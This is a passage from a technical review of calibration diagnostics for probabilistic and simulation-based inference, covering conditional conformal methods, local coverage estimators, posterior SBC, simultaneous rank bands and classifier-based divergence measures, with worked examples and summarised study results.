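The method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025) makes the conformal threshold depend on the input x through a function from a class the user chooses. It fits this function by quantile regression on the scores. The coverage error is 1 minus the target coverage for a covered case and 0 minus the target for a missed one. For every function f in the class, the average of f(x) times the coverage error is zero or close to it. If f is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, this means correct coverage in the group. If f is a positive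 weight, it means correct coverage when future inputs are more common where f is large.

We can also settle for coverage that becomes correct at each input as the data grows. This requires assumptions, typically that the distribution of answers changes smoothly with x, so that nearby cases are informative about x₀. Diagnostics need similar assumptions, because a predictor could be wrong only in a neighbourhood that the test cases miss, and so no finite test can certify calibration at every input.

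### Estimating calibration as a function of the input

The simplest diagnostic divides the inputs into bins and measures coverage in each. This works well for one or two input variables. With ten variables, splitting each in two already gives 1,024 bins, and errors can still cancel within a bin.

Regression uses the data more efficiently. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues proposed estimating the whole distribution of the PIT value at each input,

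G(α|x) = P(PIT value ≤ α | x).

For any level α, we record whether each case's PIT value is at most α, then train a model on these records to estimate G(α|x), the probability that the PIT value is at most α given x. If the predictor is calibrated at x, then G(α|x) = α for every α. When the answer has several dimensions, the same regression works with HPD values. A case's HPD value is the share of predicted probability that lies where the predicted density is higher than at the true answer.

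For PRIOR-ONLY, G(α|x) = Φ(√2·(Φ⁻¹(α) − x/2)). At α = 0.5 this is 8% for a reading of 2 and 92% for a reading of −2, which reveals the fault that the pooled PIT histogram missed. But the regression can only find errors that vary with the inputs we give it. It would expose the unfocused forecaster if we gave it the coin toss, but not if we gave it only the state of the atmosphere.

*Towards Instance-Wise Calibration*, by Dey and colleagues, uses the same estimate to correct predictions, replacing F(y|x) with G(F(y|x)|x). Unlike the pooled PIT repair, this turns PRIOR-ONLY into the exact predictor. Substituting F(θ|x) = Φ(θ) gives Φ(√2·(θ − x/2)), the cumulative distribution of N(x/2, 1/2). But PRIOR-ONLY has no information about how θ depends on x, so the regression has to learn that entire relationship.

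Estimating G is particularly hard in the tails, where few cases near a given x fall. Cucuzzella, Izbicki and Lee (2026), in *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps*, therefore restrict its shape to

G(α|x) = 1 − (1 − α^a)^b,

where a and b are positive and depend on x. With a = b = 1 the prediction needs no correction, and other values can shift, widen or narrow it. The map from α to G(α|x) is what they call a diagnostic transport map. Their local discrepancy score for an input is the average squared difference between the estimated G(α|x) and α.

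With this restriction, cases in the middle of the distribution help estimate the tails, but it introduces errors if the true G has another shape, as it does for PRIOR-ONLY. In a simulation with 25 to 100 calibration cases, the restricted map was more accurate than an unrestricted one, especially in the upper tail. Cucuzzella and colleagues recommend unrestricted maps when there are more data or when the original predictor is a flexible generative model.

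They applied the method to the US National Hurricane Center's 24-hour forecasts of Atlantic storm strength. The original prediction was a normal distribution centred on the official forecast, with the same standard deviation for every storm. They fitted the maps on 171 storms from 2000 to 2015, using each storm's strength and 13 other variables over the previous 12 hours, and tested them on 95 storms from 2016 to 2022. The mean CRPS improved by only 1%, from 6.72 to 6.65, but a version that counts only the highest 5% of forecast errors improved by 18%. The unrestricted map raised the point forecasts' root mean square error from 12.1 to 13.0 knots, while the restricted map left it almost unchanged. These scores show that the corrections helped on average, particularly in the tail, but not that the local diagnosis was right for each storm.

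In *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate coverage at one chosen level. They build prediction sets with half of the data and record, for each case in the other half, whether its set contains the truth. They then train a classifier to predict this yes-or-no result from x and recalibrate its probabilities by isotonic regression. The classifier's output estimates conditional coverage at each input. They average over five random splits to reduce the effect of chance.

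The Conditional Validity Index is the average absolute difference between the estimated coverage and the target. For PRIOR-ONLY at the 90% level, the index would be 8.2 percentage points if we knew the coverage exactly. Half of this comes from readings between about −1.5 and 1.5, where coverage is too high, and half from more extreme readings, where it is too low. Over-coverage and under-coverage contribute equally for any predictor whose average coverage is right.

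To test the index, Zhou and colleagues ranked nine methods on four simulated problems with known conditional coverage, using 2,000 cases for each ranking. The rank correlation with the true ordering, weighted towards the top places, was between 0.78 and 0.90. In the simplest problem, on average only 58% of the methods in the estimated top three belonged there, but several methods performed almost equally well. Rankings that used logistic regression as the classifier were poor on the nonlinear problem because it was too simple. Zhou and colleagues suggest using at least 800 cases.

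When inputs from nine real datasets were grouped by estimated coverage, the observed coverage in each group was close to the estimate. This is weaker evidence than the simulations, because a classifier that reported the average coverage for every input would also pass. Hourly demand for rental bikes is a more convincing example. Conformal intervals of constant width had nearly 90% coverage overall but clearly too little during commuting hours, when demand varies most. The classifier's estimates broadly followed the observed coverage over the day. Conformalized quantile regression, whose intervals can widen at busy times, had the most even coverage.

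All these diagnostics first reduce the answer to one number. L-C2ST, a local classifier two-sample test that Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues introduced in 2023, compares whole distributions at a chosen input:

1. Simulate new pairs of a true θ and data x.
2. For each x, draw another θ from the predictor.
3. Train a classifier to tell the true pairs from the predicted ones.
4. At the input of interest, draw many values from the predictor and average (d − 1/2)², where d is the classifier's probability that the pair is a true one.
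5. Repeat the training with shuffled labels to see how large this average gets by chance.

The ideal classifier gives d = p(θ|x)/(p(θ|x) + q(θ|x)), which is 1/2 wherever the two densities are equal. For PRIOR-ONLY, the average in step 4 would be 0.018 at a reading of 0 and 0.091 at a reading of 2; its upper limit is 0.25. The test needs no true draws at the input of interest, so we can apply it to a real observation. But if the classifier learns nothing, it returns 1/2 everywhere and any predictor would pass, so a pass is weak evidence unless the classifier has learned well near that input.

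### Corrected scores and tabular models

Laplante's method, PIT-CP, tries to achieve conditional coverage by constructing a score whose distribution is the same at every input. It starts with any score s(x, y), estimates that score's cumulative distribution at each x, and uses the estimated probability of a score no larger than s(x, y) as the new score. Ordinary conformal calibration on separate cases then restores the guarantee of average coverage. Because the original score is a single number, the method only has to estimate one-dimensional distributions, even if y has many dimensions. Laplante proves that the average coverage gap is at most twice the average error of the estimated distributions, where the error at each x is the largest gap between the estimated and true cumulative distributions.

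The correction changes the set's size at each input but not its shape. With the residual score, PRIOR-ONLY's 90% interval would ideally become ±1.16 at a reading of 0 and ±1.91 at a reading of 2. Coverage is then 90% at both, but the second interval is still centred on 0 instead of 1, and it is 64% wider than the exact predictor's.

In a simulation where the noise varied more than tenfold with the input, the correction reduced the average coverage gap about sevenfold with 5,000 training cases. Most of the improvement came from the first 1,000.

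Laplante then compared methods on a robot arm, predicting the torques at its seven joints from 21 measurements of position, velocity and acceleration. PIT-CP and ordinary conformal prediction both used point predictions from TabPFN. The score was the largest of the seven standardized errors, which makes every prediction set a seven-dimensional box. HPD-split used a normalizing flow, and so did CONTRA, which transforms the outcomes to a standard normal distribution and measures their distance from its centre. Laplante divided about 7,400 test cases into ten clusters of similar inputs and recorded the difference between the highest and lowest coverage. The results for 90% sets are averages over ten runs:

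| Method | Highest minus lowest coverage | Median volume | Upper quartile of volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 25 points | 391 | 391 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 12 points | 15,989 | 40,938 |
| HPD-split | 6 points | 504 | 2,056 |
| CONTRA | 6 points | 515 | 2,126 |
| PIT-CP | 6 points | 89 | 899 |

With roughly 740 test cases per cluster, even a method with perfect conditional coverage would show a difference of about 3 points by chance, so much of the remaining difference for the last three methods may be noise.

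The fairest comparison is between PIT-CP and ordinary conformal prediction, because both used the same predictions and score. PIT-CP made coverage far more even by giving easy inputs much smaller boxes and hard inputs larger ones. Its volume advantage over HPD-split and CONTRA is harder to interpret because those methods used untuned flows instead of TabPFN. Volumes in seven dimensions also exaggerate differences in width. A box with the median PIT-CP volume has sides only about 22% shorter than one with the median HPD-split volume.

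A simpler approach keeps the predictor's own HPD regions and adjusts one threshold for all inputs. Park and colleagues compared unadjusted 95% HPD regions with regions calibrated on two-thirds of the labelled cases, and estimated coverage at each of 256 test inputs using 1,000 draws from the known true distribution. With calibration, the absolute coverage error at individual inputs, averaged over the nine synthetic problems, fell from 4.1 to 1.8 percentage points for TabPFN, but only from 2.6 to 2.5 for TabICL.

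The difference arises because a single threshold moves coverage in the same direction at every input. TabPFN's unadjusted regions covered too little on average in all nine problems, so enlarging them helped at most inputs, and the error fell in eight problems. TabICL's average coverage was already closer to 95%, and its error fell in six problems and rose in three. In one of those three, average coverage moved from 94.2% to 95.3% while the error at individual inputs rose from 3.0 to 3.4 points. Part of the change may also come from giving the model fewer cases, since the two approaches use different predictions.

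Park and colleagues used TabPFN and TabICL to predict a measure of citations on a real dataset of scientific journals, and measured coverage in ten groups of similar journals over 200 random splits. The average coverage error, weighted by group size, fell from 3.7 to 1.7 points for TabPFN and from 2.8 to 1.7 for TabICL. However, the error fell in only seven of the ten groups for TabPFN and five for TabICL, and the prediction sets became about a quarter longer.

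### Holding the true parameter fixed

A scientist measuring a constant of nature may care more about how often a method would find the one true value than about all the parameter values that could have produced the data. Even an exact predictor can do badly when judged by how often it finds the true value.

Given θ, the thermometer reads θ plus noise, and the exact predictor centres its 90% interval on half the reading. The centre is therefore θ/2 on average, because the prior pulls it towards zero. The error, θ minus the centre, follows N(θ/2, 1/4), and the interval extends 1.16 either side of the centre. Coverage therefore falls from 98% at θ = 0 to 63% at θ = 2 and 25% at θ = 3. Large values of θ are rare under the prior, so average coverage is still 90%.

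We can get 90% coverage at every θ by ignoring the prior and reporting the reading plus or minus 1.64, the classical confidence interval. But its coverage then varies with the reading:

| 90% interval | Width | Coverage at x = 0 | Coverage at x = 2 | Coverage at θ = 0 | Coverage at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact predictor | 2.33 | 90% | 90% | 98% | 63% |
| Reading ± 1.64 | 3.29 | 98% | 82% | 90% | 90% |
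| PRIOR-ONLY | 3.29 | 98% | 82% | 100% | 0% |

All three are calibrated on average over the prior. The first suits someone who accepts the prior and knows the reading, and the second suits someone who wants a guarantee that does not depend on the prior. The disagreement shrinks as the data become more informative. At θ = 2, the exact predictor's coverage rises from 63% with one reading to 85% with ten and 89% with a hundred.

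An approximate predictor's errors at different parameter values may also cancel in the average. *Coverage is not enough* investigated this problem with simulations of how matter clusters in the universe. The unknown parameter, f_NL, describes how far density variations in the early universe departed from a Gaussian distribution. The researchers trained neural ratio estimators on 800 simulations with f_NL between −300 and 300, and used SBC and TARP to choose the training settings. They then applied the estimators to 1,000 simulations with f_NL = 0 and compared the results with posteriors from a conventional Gaussian likelihood.

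The cleanest comparison used the power spectrum, which measures the strength of clustering at each scale. Only these data passed all six tests for a Gaussian distribution, so the conventional posterior is most trustworthy there. Over the 1,000 simulations, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.97 for the posterior mean, but only 0.48 for the standard deviation and −0.18 for kurtosis, which describes the weight of the tails. The neural estimators thus gave nearly the same centre as the conventional posterior each time but often a different uncertainty, and their standard deviations varied more from one simulation to the next.

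The disagreement was largest when the researchers added the bispectrum, which measures clustering among triplets of points. The neural posteriors were then often too wide, and could be wider than those from either kind of data alone, although the estimator had passed the coverage tests. Adding data does not widen an exact posterior on average over the prior, so this suggests that the network failed to use the combined data well. The conventional posterior is a less reliable standard here, because the combined data failed most of the tests for a Gaussian distribution. The prior is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, since f_NL = 0 lies in the middle of a flat prior range.

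### Holding the observed dataset fixed

Ordinary SBC tests an algorithm on datasets from the whole prior, and many of these may look nothing like the one we have. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, concentrate the test on parameter values that are plausible given the real data:

1. Run the algorithm on the observed data and draw a parameter θ′ from the resulting posterior.
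2. Simulate a new dataset from θ′.
3. Run the algorithm on the observed and new data together, and take M draws.
4. Rank θ′ among these draws.
5. Repeat with new values of θ′ and check whether the ranks are uniform.

Bayes' rule lets us treat the first posterior as the prior for the new data, so the argument for ordinary SBC applies again. Suppose the observed reading is 2, which gives the posterior N(1, 1/2). We draw θ′ from it and simulate a second reading x′. The exact posterior given both readings is N((2 + x′)/3, 1/3). θ′ and x′ both average 1, so the centres of these posteriors do too, and the ranks are uniform.

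Säilynoja and colleagues use three case studies to show how the two kinds of SBC can disagree. The first is a model of 50 groups with five observations each. For some datasets, its posterior has a narrow funnel shape that MCMC explores poorly. Such datasets are rare under the prior, so ordinary SBC found no problem even with many simulations, while posterior SBC detected the bias. The second is a predator–prey model with broad priors. Ordinary SBC found problems that disappeared after conditioning on the observed data, so a user who relied on it might have tried to fix an algorithm that already worked for those data.

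The third is a neuroscience model of decision-making, fitted by an amortized neural network. Neural networks have no close equivalent to the convergence diagnostics that MCMC users have for detecting a failed run. Posterior SBC adds little computation here because the network does not need retraining for each simulated dataset.

The first posterior comes from the same algorithm that we are testing. Säilynoja and colleagues do not assume that it is correct. They argue that an error in either posterior would make the ranks non-uniform, because a biased algorithm is very unlikely to stay consistent with itself as data are added. The running example suggests more caution. Assume that each faulty predictor makes the same kind of error with two readings as with one, and that the first reading is 2:

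| Predictor | Measure | Ordinary SBC | Posterior SBC | Value if exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARROW | coverage of 90% intervals | 59% | 76% | 90% |
| SHIFTED | truths below the predicted median | 69% | 54% | 50% |
| PRIOR-ONLY | coverage of 90% intervals | 90% | 90% | 90% |

NARROW looks less overconfident because it also draws the values of θ′ from a distribution that is too narrow. SHIFTED almost passes because the values of θ′ are too high as well, which hides most of the bias in the second posterior. PRIOR-ONLY passes when we rank by θ, as in ordinary SBC. Ranking by the likelihood of the new data again fixes this.

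Posterior SBC cannot detect a wrong prior in the model code if everything else is right, because both posteriors then follow from the same wrong prior and agree with each other. Ordinary SBC can detect it because it draws the true values from the intended prior. Säilynoja and colleagues assume that the model code is correct and use posterior SBC to look for algorithm failures, so it makes sense to check the code with ordinary SBC first.

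## Sampling error, multiple tests and the power of each check

The percentages given so far for the faulty predictors assume unlimited cases. With a few hundred cases, even an exact predictor gives an uneven histogram and a coverage curve that strays from the diagonal, so we need to know how much deviation to expect by chance.

Sampling error is easy to calculate for a check at a single level. If 90% regions contain the truth 90% of the time, the observed coverage over N independent cases has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/N). With 300 cases this is 1.7 percentage points, so any result between about 86.6% and 93.4% is consistent with 90% coverage. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases. For conformal sets, the calibration set adds Beta-distributed variation in coverage.

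Whether 300 cases are enough depends on the fault and the level. At the 90% level, NARROW covers 59%, a fault that even 30 cases would nearly always reveal. SHIFTED covers 86%, and 300 cases give a result outside the unremarkable range about 66% of the time. The joint regions of WRONG CORRELATION cover 88%, which 300 cases reveal only about one time in five. Raising that to four times in five would take about 2,200 cases. At the 50% level, the same predictor covers 58%, and 300 cases reveal the fault about three times in four, so it is better to check the whole curve than the 90% level alone.

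### Bands for the whole curve

Checking more levels also raises the chance of a false alarm. If we check an exact predictor at the 10%, 50% and 90% levels, the chance that at least one result falls outside its 95% range is about 14%. Similarly, in a histogram with 50 bins, we should expect two or three bins to fall outside their 95% ranges by chance. Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021), in *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit*, plot the same random sample of 250 values with 20 bins and with 50 bins, and only the 50-bin histogram has bars outside their limits.

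They avoid bins by plotting the cumulative distribution of the ranks, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the ranks are uniform, the number at or below a point z has a binomial distribution with N trials and success probability z. They then widen the binomial limits until the whole curve stays inside them 95% of the time:

1. Simulate many sets of N uniform values.
2. For each set, find the point on its curve that is least likely under the binomial distribution, and record the two-sided tail probability there.
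3. Let γ be the value that 5% of the recorded probabilities fall below.
4. At every z, set the limits so that they cut off γ/2 of the binomial distribution on each side.

A faster method calculates γ without simulation. If r of the N values lie at or below z, the other N − r are uniform between z and 1, so the number that fall in the next interval along the curve is again binomial. Working through the intervals in order gives the probability that the whole curve stays inside the limits for any γ, and a search finds the γ for which this probability is 95%. For 250 values on a 2015 laptop, this took 0.6 seconds, compared with 10 seconds for simulation.

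Säilynoja and colleagues recommend plotting the difference between the curve and the diagonal, which makes departures easier to see. For SHIFTED, the difference forms a hump up to 20 percentage points high, because low PIT values are too common. For NARROW, it rises to 16 points on the left and falls to −16 on the right. HPD and TARP curves are also cumulative distributions of ranks, so the same bands apply to them.

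The older Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses only the largest gap between the curve and the diagonal, which makes it weak in the tails. With 300 cases, it rejects uniformity at the 5% significance level if the gap exceeds about 7.8 percentage points anywhere. If 8% of PIT values fell below 0.02, that would be four times the expected share, but the gap there would be only 6 points, too small to reject uniformity. The simultaneous bands are narrower at the ends, where chance variation is smaller.

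Säilynoja and colleagues compared their bands with specialised tests on samples of 100 values distorted in three ways. The bands performed about as well as the best test for each distortion, except when values clustered towards the middle, which some other tests detected more often. PIT values cluster this way when a predictor is underconfident, so detecting mild underconfidence with the bands may take more simulations.

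### How many draws to take for each case

With M draws, a rank can take only M + 1 values, so a nominal 90% band may contain fewer than 90% of them. Akbari (2026), in *A Calibration Audit of a Gaia XP White-Dwarf Main-Sequence Binary Catalog*, used 50 draws to check a neural network that infers the properties of paired stars from their light. Dividing the rank by 50 gives a value between 0.05 and 0.95 for ranks 3 to 47, which are 45 of the 51 possible ranks, so an exact predictor would score 88.2%. The network averaged 87.9% over four runs, which is almost exactly right, though it would look slightly overconfident if the target were taken to be 90%. With 99 draws, the band contains 90 of the 100 possible ranks, so the target is 90% without adjustment.

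Histograms can mislead for the same reason. If we sort 51 possible ranks into 20 bins, eleven bins get three ranks and nine get two, so even an exact predictor should produce some bars 50% taller than others. Choosing M so that M + 1 is a multiple of the number of bins avoids this. Stan's *testing uniformity* also warns that off-by-one errors and faulty bin boundaries can easily create artefacts at the edges.

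For a fixed amount of computing, Modrák and colleagues expect the greatest sensitivity when the number of draws per case is of the same order as the number of cases. With MCMC, however, taking fewer draws saves little computing, because each run has a warm-up phase that produces no usable draws, and checking convergence takes the equivalent of at least 100 independent draws. Taking many more draws than this brings little benefit unless we can run many thousands of simulations.

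MCMC draws are also correlated with each other, which distorts the ranks. If a chain moves so slowly that its 99 draws are almost identical, the truth lies below or above all of them. The rank is then 0 or 99, and the histogram has a spike at each end even if the chain is sampling from the exact posterior. Milder correlation has a smaller effect, but it still makes the smallest and largest draws less extreme than they would be if the draws were independent, so the truth falls outside them too often and the predictor looks overconfident.

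The usual remedy is thinning, which means keeping only every T-th draw. T is often set to the number of draws divided by the effective sample size, which is the number of independent draws that would estimate a quantity equally well. The effective sample size depends on the quantity, so Talts and colleagues compute it for 19 quantiles and use the smallest value. Säilynoja and colleagues compute it for the centre and the tails and use the smaller value. On simulated chains, both rules and a simpler one based on the mean brought the false alarm rate close to the intended 5%.

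Thinning can discard most of the draws. When Säilynoja and colleagues applied SBC to the eight-schools model, they kept 150 of every 3,000 draws. Thinning is only needed for computing the ranks, and estimates such as the posterior mean are usually more accurate with all the draws.

### U shapes from priors with sharp edges

Many simulation studies give each parameter a uniform prior between two limits. Jalali Kanafi and Movahed (2026), in *Quantifying Weighted Morphological Content of Large-Scale Structures via Simulation-Based Inference*, used such priors for five cosmological parameters. They ranked the true values from 3,000 simulations among 5,000 draws from their networks. The ranks were close to uniform for the two parameters the data constrained well, but several rank histograms for the other three were U-shaped.

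An exact posterior gives uniform ranks even when the data carry little information about a parameter. If they carry none, the exact posterior is the uniform prior. True values near the prior's limits then get ranks near 0 or the maximum, values elsewhere get the other ranks, and each rank is equally common. Jalali Kanafi and Movahed argue that a U shape is to be expected with such weak data because true values near the limits get extreme ranks, but this does not explain the shape.

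A more likely cause, which they also mention, is that neural networks have difficulty representing the sudden drop to zero at a limit. Suppose the exact posterior is uniform between 0 and 1, but the network reports a normal curve with the same mean and variance, cut off at the limits. The curve puts too little probability near the edges, and this real error produces the U shape, with 18% of PIT values below 0.1 and 18% above 0.9 instead of 10% each.

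The error may not matter much in this study, because the posteriors for the three parameters are almost as wide as the priors, and Jalali Kanafi and Movahed base their conclusions on the other two. A greater concern is that they ran SBC on the same simulations they had used to decide when to stop training and which networks to keep. This can make the calibration look better than it would on new simulations.

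Tirapongprasert and Ho (2026), in *Learning at the Edge*, try to remove the problem by adding smooth tails to the distribution of training parameters, so that the network also trains on values beyond the limits. In a test with two parameters and 6,000 training simulations, the posteriors got worse towards the edge under ordinary uniform training but were good throughout when tails were added. The advantage persisted with 4, 8 and 16 parameters, although with 16 most of the training simulations lay outside the original range. *Don't Cut Corners* (2026) reports that the method made inference more robust in most of the configurations tested.

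However, Tirapongprasert and Ho measured accuracy against posteriors that assume a normal prior. If the prior is uniform, the exact posterior has a sharp edge, and we would still have to cut the network's distribution off at the limits. Their results therefore support wider training but do not show directly that it would flatten the rank histograms.

### Testing many parameters

Simultaneous bands control false alarms for one curve, but SBC usually produces one curve per parameter. Akbari's network infers six parameters. If we test each at the 5% level and the tests are independent, an exact predictor has a 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%, chance of failing at least one.

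The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the six tests uses 0.83% instead of 5%. This brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to 5% or less but makes real faults harder to detect. With 300 cases, the chance of detecting SHIFTED from the coverage of its 90% intervals falls from 66% to 43%. With 100 parameters, it falls to 18%.

Modrák and colleagues point out that adding test quantities creates the same dilemma. They have found in practice that quantities computed from the same inputs tend to depart from uniformity together, which makes the correction less urgent, but there is no general rule for how much weaker the correction can be. A practical alternative is to repeat the check with new simulations for any parameter that fails. An exact predictor would fail the second time only 5% of the time, whereas a serious fault would show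 up again.

In one experiment, Modrák and colleagues followed the results for a correct posterior as they added simulations. Some quantities crossed the 5% threshold for a while, usually by a small margin. Someone who keeps adding simulations and stops at the first failure will therefore reject a correct program more than 5% of the time. Fixing the number of simulations in advance prevents this.

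### Measuring the error instead of testing for it

Even a perfectly conducted test may detect errors too small to matter. Gelman objects in *Simulation-based calibration* that SBC tests a hypothesis we don't expect to be true, because practical algorithms are almost never exact. If a predictor's standard deviations are 1% too small, its 90% intervals cover 89.7% of outcomes. That error is harmless for most purposes, but with 60,000 simulations we would detect it about 80% of the time.

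A p-value is also a poor measure of how large an error is. If we observe 86% coverage at the 90% level, the p-value is about 0.02 with 300 cases and less than 0.0001 with 1,200. Gelman would prefer a measure like R-hat, which MCMC users compute to compare chains. R-hat approaches 1 as the chains agree more closely, but users don't expect it to equal exactly 1.

The observed coverage, reported with its standard error, is already such a measure, but an average over parameters can hide a serious fault. Akbari added a small distortion to the stars' spectra, imitating an error in the telescope's calibration. Average coverage fell only from 88% to 85%, but coverage for one of the six parameters, the companion fraction, fell to 79%. A test of uniformity detected the miscalibration, with a p-value below 0.00001 in all four runs.

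Yao and Domke (2023), in *Discriminative Calibration*, propose a single measure that covers all the parameters and their relationships. They train a classifier to tell true parameter values from the predictor's draws:

1. Simulate a true θ and data x, and take M draws from q(θ|x).
2. Make M + 1 examples, each consisting of x and one parameter value. Label one value as the truth and the others as draws.
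3. Repeat for many simulations, and train the classifier on some of them.
4. On the remaining simulations, average the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label.
5. Subtract the score of a classifier that ignores the parameter values and always reports the overall proportions of the two labels.

If the predictor is exact, the truth and the draws have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than those proportions. The size of any improvement over them shows how easily the classifier can tell the draws of a wrong predictor from the truth.

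When we weight the examples so that truths and draws count equally, the best possible improvement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over x. With r as the equal mixture of the true distribution p and the predicted distribution q, this is

½·KL(p‖r) + ½·KL(q‖r),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero only if p and q are equal, apart from differences that have probability zero, and reaches its maximum of log 2, or 0.69, if they do not overlap. In the running example, it is about 0.09 for both NARROW and PRIOR-ONLY and 0.03 for SHIFTED. Unlike a p-value, it does not shrink or grow systematically because we ran more simulations, once the classifier is good enough.

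In another version, the classifier receives the truth and all M draws together and must identify the truth. As M grows, the best possible improvement approaches KL(p‖q), the difference between the mean log scores of the predictor and an exact one. The difference is 0.81 for NARROW, 0.35 for PRIOR-ONLY and 0.13 for SHIFTED. We could calculate these values directly only because the running example's exact posterior is known.

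Rank-based SBC is a special case in which the classifier receives only the rank of each value, not the value itself or x. It can then succeed only if the ranks of the true values are not uniform, which an SBC histogram would show. PRIOR-ONLY gives uniform ranks, so this classifier does no better than chance. When the classifier receives θ and x, its best possible output depends on the ratio p(θ|x)/q(θ|x), a test quantity that Modrák and colleagues proved can detect any error. We cannot calculate this ratio, so training the classifier on simulations is a way to estimate it.

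Yao and Domke offer a test for users who still want one. It keeps the trained classifier fixed and shuffles the labels within each held-out simulation. The p-value is the share of shuffles on which the classifier scores at least as well as on the real labels. If the draws are independent, the test is valid for any classifier and any number of simulations. A single test covers all the parameters, so it needs no correction for multiple tests.

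They first confirmed, with 16 parameters, that the classifier test had the correct rate of false alarms, then compared its power with that of SBC on a normal model. They either added a bias of 0.01 to 0.2 to every predicted mean or multiplied the predicted covariance by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. Over 1,000 repetitions, the classifier test always had more power than SBC with a Bonferroni correction, and sometimes as much as SBC with ten times as many simulations.

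This comparison favours the classifier. The faults affected every parameter in the same way, so the classifier, as a joint test, could add up the evidence, while SBC examined each parameter separately. For example, a bias of 0.1 standard deviations in each of 16 independent parameters is a bias of 0.4 standard deviations in their sum. The classifier also received the logarithm of the predicted density. Using SBC to rank the sum or the likelihood as well might have removed much of the classifier's advantage.

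The method can also use correlated MCMC draws without thinning if the classifier scores each value separately, so that it cannot identify the draws by their similarity to each other. Yao and Domke prove that the best such classifier still attains the same divergence. The shuffling test cannot use correlated draws this way, because they are not interchangeable with an independent true value. On three benchmark problems, the estimated divergence fell gradually towards zero as MCMC ran for longer, as Gelman's preferred kind of measure should.

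The main weakness, as with L-C2ST, is that a poor classifier underestimates the error. Its expected score on new data cannot exceed the true divergence, so a clearly positive result is stronger evidence than a result near zero. In a cosmological problem with 14 parameters, Yao and Domke found that a network that used only the parameters and data was much worse at recognising draws than a classifier given the predicted log density, and so produced a lower estimate of the divergence.

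With the better classifier, they compared single normalizing flows with mixtures of five, for three ways of summarising the same kind of galaxy data. The table gives the estimated divergence and its standard error:

| Numbers in the data summary | Single flow | Mixture of five |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 0.015 ± 0.004 | 0.013 ± 0.004 |
| 151 | 0.076 ± 0.007 | 0.044 ± 0.006 |
| 1,031 | 0.068 ± 0.007 | 0.035 ± 0.006 |

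All six predictors would fail a test of exactness, so a user could not choose between them from that test alone. The divergences show that mixing flows roughly halves the error for the two larger summaries and makes no clear difference for the smallest. They do not show whether a predictor is too narrow, too wide or biased, so Yao and Domke also plot the classifier's output against individual parameters. Like SBC, the divergence averages over all inputs, whereas L-C2ST uses a classifier to check a single input.

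### What each check costs

The sbi guide *How to choose a diagnostic tool* estimates that SBC and expected coverage each need about 300 new simulations. That is enough to detect large faults. With 300 cases, SHIFTED's average PIT value of 0.36 is about eight standard errors below the correct 0.50. But 300 cases are too few to detect predictions that are only a few per cent too narrow.

| Check | Typical number of cases | Additional work |
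|---|---|---|
| PIT or SBC | about 300 | draws for each case, unless the cumulative distribution is available |
| HPD coverage | about 300 | draws and predicted densities |
| TARP | 500 in the original experiments | choosing reference points and a distance |
| L-C2ST | more than 1,000 | training a classifier |
| Discriminative calibration | 500 to 2,000 in the published experiments | training a classifier |
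| Conformal prediction | about 1,000 for calibration | further cases to measure coverage |

sbi warns that badly chosen settings can make TARP less powerful. It recommends running as many of the checks as the simulation budget allows. The same simulations can serve for PIT, SBC, HPD coverage and TARP, so the extra checks cost little.

The simulator may take up most of the computing time. In Yao and Domke's cosmological problem, one simulation takes about 5,000 processor hours, so 2,000 new ones would take 10 million. An amortized network can produce draws for all of them with little further computation, whereas MCMC needs a new fit for each one. If one fit takes ten minutes, 300 fits take 50 processor hours and 1,000 take about 167.

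Gelman therefore often starts with a single simulated dataset. He picks reasonable parameter values, simulates data and checks that the estimates are close to those values, since many mistakes are severe enough to show up immediately. In a model with many groups, such as schools or hospitals, one dataset also lets us check the intervals of many group-level parameters. With 100 groups, 90% intervals should contain roughly 90 of the true values. However, the groups share the same overall parameters, so their errors are correlated and the binomial formula understates how much the count can vary by chance.

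## What the checks showed when used side by side

Baattrup and colleagues compared several measures on a problem whose exact answer we can calculate. They drew z uniformly between −5 and 5 and set x = z² plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. They trained four models on 50,000 cases and tested them on 10,000. The regression model reports a single value. The Gaussian model reports a normal distribution whose centre and width depend on x. The mixture model combines two normal distributions, and the normalizing flow can represent almost any shape. The figures are averages over five training runs:

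| Model | Root mean square error | Mean CRPS | Histogram mismatch (χ²) | Calibration deviance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 2.877 | 2.487 | 434,000 | not applicable |
| Gaussian | 4.049 | 1.509 | 5,400 | 0.0057 |
| Mixture | 4.062 | 1.286 | 61 | 0.0109 |
| Flow | 4.091 | 1.285 | 53 | 0.0117 |

The regression model scores better on root mean square error by predicting 0 for every x. That is the average of the two possible answers, but it is far from both for most values of x. Averaging the flow's 500 draws into one prediction also lowers its root mean square error, to 2.879, but raises its CRPS to 2.486.

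The χ² column checks marginal calibration by comparing a histogram of one draw per case with a histogram of the true values, using 50 bins. Baattrup and colleagues give 49 as the expected value for a perfect model, but this assumes the histogram of true values has no chance variation. If the two histograms varied independently, the expected value would be about 98. The values 53 and 61 are therefore both unremarkable, while the Gaussian model clearly fails.

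The calibration deviance, which is the area between the coverage curve and the diagonal, ranks the Gaussian model first.

### The deviance that chance alone produces

Baattrup and colleagues set their thresholds by split conformal prediction, with 1,000 calibration cases and the negative log density as the score. They measured coverage on the other 9,000 test cases. Conformal coverage is close to the target for any model, so we can calculate the deviance to expect from chance:

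1. At a stated level c, the coverage of a threshold set with 1,000 cases varies around c with variance c(1 − c)/1,000.
2. Measuring that coverage on 9,000 cases adds a variance of c(1 − c)/9,000.
3. The error is roughly normal, so its average absolute size is √(2/π), or 0.798, times its standard deviation.
4. The average of √(c(1 − c)) over all levels from 0 to 1 is π/8, or 0.393.

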